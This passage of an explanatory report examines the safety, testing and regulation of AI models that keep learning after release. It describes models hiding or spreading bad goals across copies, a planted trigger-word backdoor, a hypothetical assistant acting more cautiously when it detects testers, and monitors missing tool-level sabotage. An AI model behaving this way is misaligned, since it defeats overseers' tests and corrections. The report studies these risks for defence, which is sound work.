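Developers could also repeat character training, which teaches a model the personality and values its developer wants. The post suggests adding a little each day to a loop like Cursor's, before the new version goes live. Safety training done afterwards restored little of the model's refusal behaviour in the Absolute-Zero experiment, while replaying safety examples during fine-tuning worked well in *Unforgotten Safety*. These results favour mixing character training into every update over adding it at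 the end, though the two studies used different models and neither tested a model's character.

The second prediction is that an agent may reorganise its goals by thinking about them. The post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for coming to see one's existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. People do this when they move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on total welfare. An agent that has learned to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these values conflict. It might decide that one of them always takes priority and save that conclusion as a rule. A frozen chatbot could reason the same way, but it would lose the conclusion when the conversation ended.

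The post acknowledges that several researchers don't expect this. An agent can think hard about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. The post answers that planning already involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so any capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals. It concedes that it is much less clear whether an agent would also question its highest goals. Some developers invite such questioning, though. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on its values and find that it endorses them.

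Reflection can improve values as well as damage them, so preventing it altogether isn't obviously the right aim. The post instead recommends that agents reason and store their conclusions in ordinary language, so that a monitoring program might notice a worrying change. It also suggests that thorough character training might keep reflection from overturning an agent's basic motives.

The third prediction is that values will spread between copies of a model. At present, a chatbot can influence other conversations only indirectly. The post cites reports of chatbot characters that persuaded users to post "seed prompts" online that other people could use to bring up the same character. Copies that share a memory or receive the same weight updates could influence each other directly. Coding agents that read and edit a shared instruction file can already do this in a simple way.

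Some values would spread more easily than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to write notes that pass its aims to later copies, while one that cares only about finishing its current task has no reason to write more than what helps with the work. A shared memory could therefore gradually fill with the aims that most lead agents to spread them. The post attributes this argument to Alex Mallen, who adds that most such aims are dangerous. This selection argument is plausible, but the cases so far involve odd personalities passed along by people, and none shows a stable goal spreading through an agent's memory.

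### Misalignment that starts after the audit

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, applies a similar argument to the reports that AI companies publish about their models' risks. Redwood observes that these reports usually rely on tests before release. It describes a model that develops bad aims only after those tests, whereas the more familiar worry is that a model already has bad aims and hides them during testing.

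Suppose a model adopts a harmful long-term aim in one task out of a million. An audit of 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of including such a case, while 10 million tasks in real use would produce about ten. The audit's chance could be even lower if the trigger is something that tests don't reproduce, such as an unusually ambitious project with real money and computers. One of the ten copies could then spread the aim through shared code, memory files or altered system prompts, or by interfering with the servers that run other copies. None of this requires the model to fool its auditors, so Redwood thinks it might become possible in less capable models than deliberate deception would.

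Redwood's example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as this odd character trait spread through public posts. The episode shows that behaviour can spread among copies after release, but it was conspicuous and involved no long-term plan. Redwood considered a dangerous version of this spread quite unlikely for the models of the time, because they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. It expected those obstacles to weaken as models improved.

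Redwood argues that with each increase in capability, the fact that earlier models didn't do this becomes weaker evidence that a slightly better one won't, since capability is what would make such spread possible. There may also be no careless early attempts to serve as a warning, because an agent might wait for a good opportunity. The attempts that do occur could therefore be the ones most likely to succeed.

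An experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the point that a model can pass a safety test and still be unsafe. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that included three trigger words and to refuse those that didn't. On the ordinary safety test, 4.2% of its answers were harmful, close to the 1.8% before this training, but adding the trigger words raised the rate to 63.3%. The researchers planted the trigger on purpose, and it is unknown whether ordinary use would produce anything similar.

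### Would continued training correct a wrong goal?

Before language models became widespread, AI safety researchers debated whether continued training would make a model with the wrong goal safer. The optimistic view is that bad behaviour lowers the reward, so the next update makes that behaviour less likely, whereas a frozen model would keep making the same mistake.

Continued training may not correct a model's goals, because updates respond to behaviour and not to the goal behind it. If a model has a different goal but always does what training rewards, every attempt earns the same reward, and a method like GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between attempts, has no basis for an update. A model that understood this could behave well until it found a way to switch off its own training. It might also protect its goal less deliberately, by steering towards situations in which acting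 on that goal earns a high reward, so that each update strengthens it. Human evolution is a cautionary comparison, because natural selection still acts on people, yet they use contraception and pursue other aims that don't maximise their number of descendants.

A second reply is that continued training for 1,000 steps is equivalent, up to that point, to ordinary training for 1,000 steps followed by release, except that the model acts in the real world while it trains. The next update can correct a rude answer, but it can't undo permanent damage the model has already caused.

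Both sides may be right about different faults. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists faster correction as a possible benefit of continual learning, because a developer who sees an agent mishandle a new situation could retrain it quickly instead of adding another line to its system prompt. This should work for visible, reversible faults, and the repair by Wang and colleagues suggests it could take little data. It offers much less protection against a goal that the model conceals. The post also cautions that a method that teaches skills well might not teach values as well.

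### Are notes safer than weight changes?

According to the post, changes to goals are much more dangerous when the updates are unbounded and unreadable, so text notes are safer than weight updates in most respects. If an agent saves the rule "refunds earn high ratings", a developer can find the sentence, see when the agent wrote it and delete it. A filter can also check each note before the agent saves it. If training put the same tendency into the weights, the developer would have to discover it from the agent's behaviour.

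Removing notes is also a more precise repair. In the experiments with short histories, the models showed no unsafe behaviour when the histories were absent. Restoring an old checkpoint removes the damage just as completely but also loses the useful lessons. Further training keeps those lessons but may leave some of the damage, as it did with Absolute-Zero.

People can read an agent's notes and still miss the danger in them. The coding strategies that halved an agent's refusals were advice about fixing bugs, and the three-attempt procedure looked harmless. Das and colleagues built a monitor that checked one model's reasoning for signs of trouble. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when the agent had changed its tools, because the fault was in the tool's code and the reasoning often looked normal. Large collections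 of notes also take time to check, and an agent may store memories as vectors, which people can't read.

Notes are riskier than weights in that they are easier to copy. The post describes a scenario in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and lessons, then starts new agents with those files in their context. To copy itself through its weights, it would have to steal them from a well-guarded server. The model behind Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, while 50,000 tokens of notes fit in roughly 200 kilobytes, small enough to email. An adapter is also fairly small, but it works only with the model it was trained for, while any sufficiently capable model could read the notes. Even so, the post presents values spreading through a shared memory that nobody can read as a greater worry than an agent copying its own files.

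## Testing and regulating a model that keeps changing

Repeated updates can weaken a model's refusals, so its developer needs to know whether the current version is still safe. A safety test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, with the notes, tools and instructions it had at the time. For a frozen model, the result stays useful until the next release. Cursor has released versions of Composer as often as every five hours. At that rate, a two-week outside evaluation would end about 67 versions after the one it tested.

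### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, it updates its weights whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

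Six months later, CodeBot may know much more about breaking into computers, because security researchers discussed their legitimate work with it. It may also refuse less often. Many people who object to a refusal have a good reason, such as testing their own company's network, so training on user satisfaction can teach the model to give in to anyone who objects. CodeBot may even have learned to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously, in which case a new test would also be misleading.

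The example is hypothetical, though the experiments in the previous section show that refusals can weaken in this way. Testers need to examine both saved notes and changed weights. The Initiative treats notes as the easier case, but notes alone weakened the refusals of an agent that Shao and colleagues studied.

Even if a model were tested more thoroughly before release, it would still need testing afterward. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, proves that passing black-box tests, which examine only a model's answers, cannot guarantee that the model will be aligned after an update.

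### The cost of testing every version

The AI researcher Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, argues that current safety tests assume a static model and cost too much to repeat continually. How much they cost depends on the kind of test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of test prompts, and its developer wants to notice if an update doubles the rate to 0.2%. A standard formula gives the number of prompts needed for each of the two versions:

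n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The test needs so many prompts because harmful answers are rare. Even with 23,500 prompts, the old version would give only about 24 harmful answers and the new one about 47.

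A release every five hours comes to about 1,750 versions a year, so testing them all would take about 41 million prompts. If producing and automatically marking each answer costs one cent, the tests would cost about $410,000 a year, which a large company could afford. But that estimate covers only short answers and one kind of harm. The same number of agent tasks at $1 each would cost $41 million a year. Experts who test by hand whether a model helps with biological weapons couldn't repeat their work every five hours, whatever the budget.

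The number of separate models also matters. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model, updated every minute. That would produce about 263 million versions a year, and testing them in the same way would take more than six trillion prompts.

Developers can use fewer prompts if they measure the original release once on a very large set and treat its rate as known. Each later version then needs only about 9,900 prompts. Comparing each version with the original also reveals gradual changes.

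Sequential testing saves more prompts by checking the evidence after every answer. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this in the 1940s, in which a program keeps a running total. Each harmful answer adds ln(0.002/0.001) = 0.69, and each harmless one subtracts 0.001. The version fails if the total reaches 3.47 and passes if it falls to −1.58, which gives roughly the same error rates as before. A version with no harmful answers passes after about 1,580 prompts, and one that gives six harmful answers in the first 690 prompts fails at the sixth. An unchanged version needs about 4,700 prompts on average.

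Another option is to run the full test only when the model has measurably drifted. A program compares the current model's probabilities with those of the tested version on a fixed set of prompts, and starts a full test if the KL divergence exceeds a limit. This check can take much less compute because it doesn't require sampling enough answers to find rare harmful ones. If the model's chance of refusing a request falls from 99.9% to 98%, the probabilities show the change even though nearly every sampled answer is still a refusal.

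| Procedure | Prompts per full test | Prompts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Test each version and compare it with another | 23,500 | 41 million |
| Compare each version with a known original rate | 9,900 | 17 million |
| The same comparison, tested sequentially | About 4,700 if nothing has changed | 8 million |
| Full test only after drift, assumed to happen once a week | 23,500 | 1.2 million, plus the drift checks |

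Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With the 5% error rate above, half the errors would be apparent rises, so a model that never changed would trigger about 44 alarms a year. Retesting each flagged version on new prompts would reduce these to about one a year and take only about a million extra prompts. But a real rise would then have to show up in two tests before anyone acted on it.

Chan warns that a model may also overfit to repeated tests, especially if the results become part of its training signal. Keeping test conversations out of the training data only partly solves this, because developers who keep adjusting the training until a version passes will select for versions that do well on those particular prompts. They therefore need a supply of new prompts, as well as some that they never use to choose between versions.

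Chan suggests some tests that need fewer resources, including classifiers that check a model's answers during use and probes, which are small programs that read its internal activity. Metamorphic tests are useful when the right answer may change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change, so a tester can check that the two responses match without knowing the current law. But a model that makes the same mistake in both cases also passes. Chan thinks these methods are unlikely to be sufficient.

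### Drift limits and re-test triggers

The Initiative proposes requiring a model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested version. Such a limit can provide a guarantee if it is strict enough. For the rate of harmful answers to double from 0.1% to 0.2%, the average KL divergence of the new version from the tested one, over the same prompts, must be at least

0.002 × ln(0.002/0.001) + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999) = 0.00039

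If the true divergence is smaller than this, the rate on those prompts can't have doubled. But in an experiment by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, a model fine-tuned to use software tools had a divergence of 1.26, more than 3,000 times as large. That figure comes from prompts for the new task, and the change on safety prompts might have been much smaller. Still, a limit strict enough to replace testing would probably rule out a lot of useful learning. A looser limit can be used to decide when to test the model again.

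The choice of prompts matters as much as the limit. Suppose the model's chance of refusing one kind of dangerous request falls from 99% to 50%. The divergence on that request is 1.61, but if only one prompt in 100,000 is of that kind, it adds 0.000016 to the average. Testing on a sample of ordinary conversations would therefore miss the change. The developer needs a separate limit for sensitive requests, but can still miss a danger that nobody thought to include in the test.

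Drift shouldn't be the only trigger for testing. Other triggers could include a serious incident, a new source of training data, a new tool or a fixed number of updates. The Initiative also recommends that evaluators state how long they expect their results to remain valid.

### Update logs and separate components

An update log records what each version learned and when. If a fault appears in one version and persists in later ones, developers can trace it quickly using the log and the saved checkpoints. They test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the first faulty one, and repeat. Eleven tests are enough to search a year's 1,750 versions. Full copies of a one-terabyte model would take about 1.75 petabytes a year, but saving only the differences between versions, which can be 20 times smaller, would reduce this to about 90 terabytes.

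A log is less useful when a model gets worse gradually, because there is no single faulty version to find. It also doesn't prevent harm, and a detailed log stores users' conversations, which a company may later have to delete.

The Initiative also suggests separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Developers can already freeze a base model and train only an adapter. But the model's output depends on both, so the adapter can weaken refusals even though the base model's weights stay the same. Chan cites research suggesting that skills depend on a broad foundation of other skills, which would make safety behaviour hard to isolate.

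A separate, frozen filter that checks the model's answers is more practical, because updates to the model can't change the filter. But as the model keeps learning, a filter that recognises today's malware may miss malware that the model learns to write in a different style.

### Monitoring a model's internal activity

The Initiative suggests using methods from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to find the internal features that produce refusals and then checking after each batch of updates that those features still work. If there were 50 such features, a program could check them all, whereas nobody can test every possible prompt. The check might also detect damage before the model's behaviour changes.

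The Initiative acknowledges that current methods mostly describe a fixed model. An update could move the refusal mechanism to other features, causing a false alarm. It could also leave the known features in place while another part of the network overrides them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One language model is trained to describe the activity in words, and a second is trained to reconstruct the activity from that description. The reconstruction can succeed only if the description carries a lot of information. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool could therefore help with CodeBot's habit of behaving better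 during tests. But both translating models start as copies of the model they study, so developers would presumably have to check them, and perhaps retrain them, as that model changed.

Anthropic now gives this kind of monitoring priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may reveal less. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity directly. Until that is done, it would be safer to use these methods alongside behavioural tests of a changing model than to replace those tests.

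### The EU's rules for systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act defines AI systems to include those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act's specific provisions on continued learning apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

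The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

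The same paragraph makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the act's preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time.

No provider can list future weight changes, because they depend on data that doesn't exist yet. The exception is workable only if the provider can instead specify how the system will learn and how much its performance may change. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, interprets the exception this way in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). It considers changes from online learning exempt if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

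Suppose a retailer uses each year's applications to retrain a system that ranks job applicants. The system's provider could declare in advance that accuracy must stay above 85% and that selection rates for men and women must stay within three percentage points of each other. The first assessment would then cover a retrained version that met both limits, but not one with a gap of five points. The act doesn't set such numbers, and CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition allows more updates without a new assessment, but the provider has to assess more possibilities at the start.

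Many small updates can also add up to a large one. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it notes this would add to providers' work. EU guidance on product rules already lets providers skip repeat tests for aspects that a modification doesn't affect. That may save little testing for a neural network, because changing shared weights could affect almost any of its behaviour.

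Even an update within the declared limits can make another system less safe. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of an operation and another to monitor patients afterwards. The monitoring system sounds an alarm sooner for patients whose estimated risk is above 10%. If an update to the first system lowers a patient's estimate from 12% to 8%, that patient now gets later alarms, even though the new estimate may be more accurate and the monitoring system hasn't changed.

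### Feedback loops and postponed duties

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops as cycles in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. For example, a hiring system that wrongly rejects graduates of one college gets no data on how well they would have worked. If it then trains only on the people it selected, nothing corrects the error. A provider could reduce the risk by having people review a random sample of rejected applicants.

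Another paragraph requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate, which would include attacks by users who vote for false statements. But the rule on feedback loops might not prevent a failure like GPT-4o's sycophancy, even in a high-risk system, because whether flattery counts as a biased output is debatable.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It left the exception for continued learning unchanged. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the plans providers must have for monitoring their systems after release.

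High-risk systems on the market before the new dates don't have to meet the duties unless their design changes significantly. The amendment's explanation of this grace period doesn't mention changes from learning. If new weights don't count as a significant design change, a system released in 2027 could learn for years without ever being assessed.

### Predetermined plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that plans for AI devices describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

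For example, a plan for software that finds broken bones in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners. It could require each version to find at least 95% of the fractures in 2,000 images that the manufacturer keeps out of training, and to stay below a specified rate of false alarms. A version that failed either test would not be released to hospitals. The manufacturer would have to apply separately to add tumour detection if the original plan didn't include it.

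The main difference from the EU's exception is that the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas many providers of high-risk systems in the EU assess their own. Both approaches suit a system with a narrow job and a clear measure of success. Such a plan is much harder to write for a chatbot, because it would need to set an acceptable range for each of the chatbot's many skills.

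### Which rules reach a general-purpose model

The high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose, so they usually don't cover a general chatbot or coding assistant. CERRE also points out that general-purpose systems lack an initial conformity assessment, which leaves no baseline for deciding whether an update is substantial.

The rules can still affect a general-purpose model through a customer. A company that uses one to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the supplier then updates the model every five hours, the hiring tool changes too. CERRE says that replacing the underlying model may be a substantial modification, depending on what was anticipated in the first assessment. The customer could ask for a fixed version. The act requires a written agreement about the information and technical access the customer needs, but CERRE finds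 that it mostly doesn't address how companies should notify each other of changes.

Live training also makes it harder to separate testing from release. The act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE says an A/B test, in which a company shows a new version to some of its users, could count either as research or as the release of a modified system. The act has a procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, which requires a test plan and participants' consent, but no equivalent for general-purpose models.

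The act's separate duties for general-purpose models suit continual updates better. Providers of the most powerful ones, which the act classes as having "systemic risk", must evaluate them and assess and reduce the risks, whatever the models' intended purpose. But the act identifies these models partly by the computing power used to train them. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, that training compute will become a less reliable guide if models gain abilities through use. California's SB 53 also relies on a computing threshold. A smaller model could start below both thresholds and pass an audit, then learn dangerous biology while being used in a pharmaceutical laboratory.

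Responsibility for harm may also become harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that prevents its model from discriminating by race, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use unintentionally makes the model discriminate. The agent caused the change but may be the least able to detect it. Rules focused on the developer's conduct would miss part of the problem, because the harmful change happened after the developer finished its work.

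This problem is smaller for a shared model like Composer, because the company that collects the feedback also runs the training and decides when to release each version. A regulator could require that company to keep logs, test for drift and save old checkpoints. If each user has separate weights, regulators may have to examine individual copies or, as Wilf-Townsend suggests, limit how developers let their models change. Examining individual copies could raise serious privacy concerns, since a personal assistant's updates may reflect much of its user's life.
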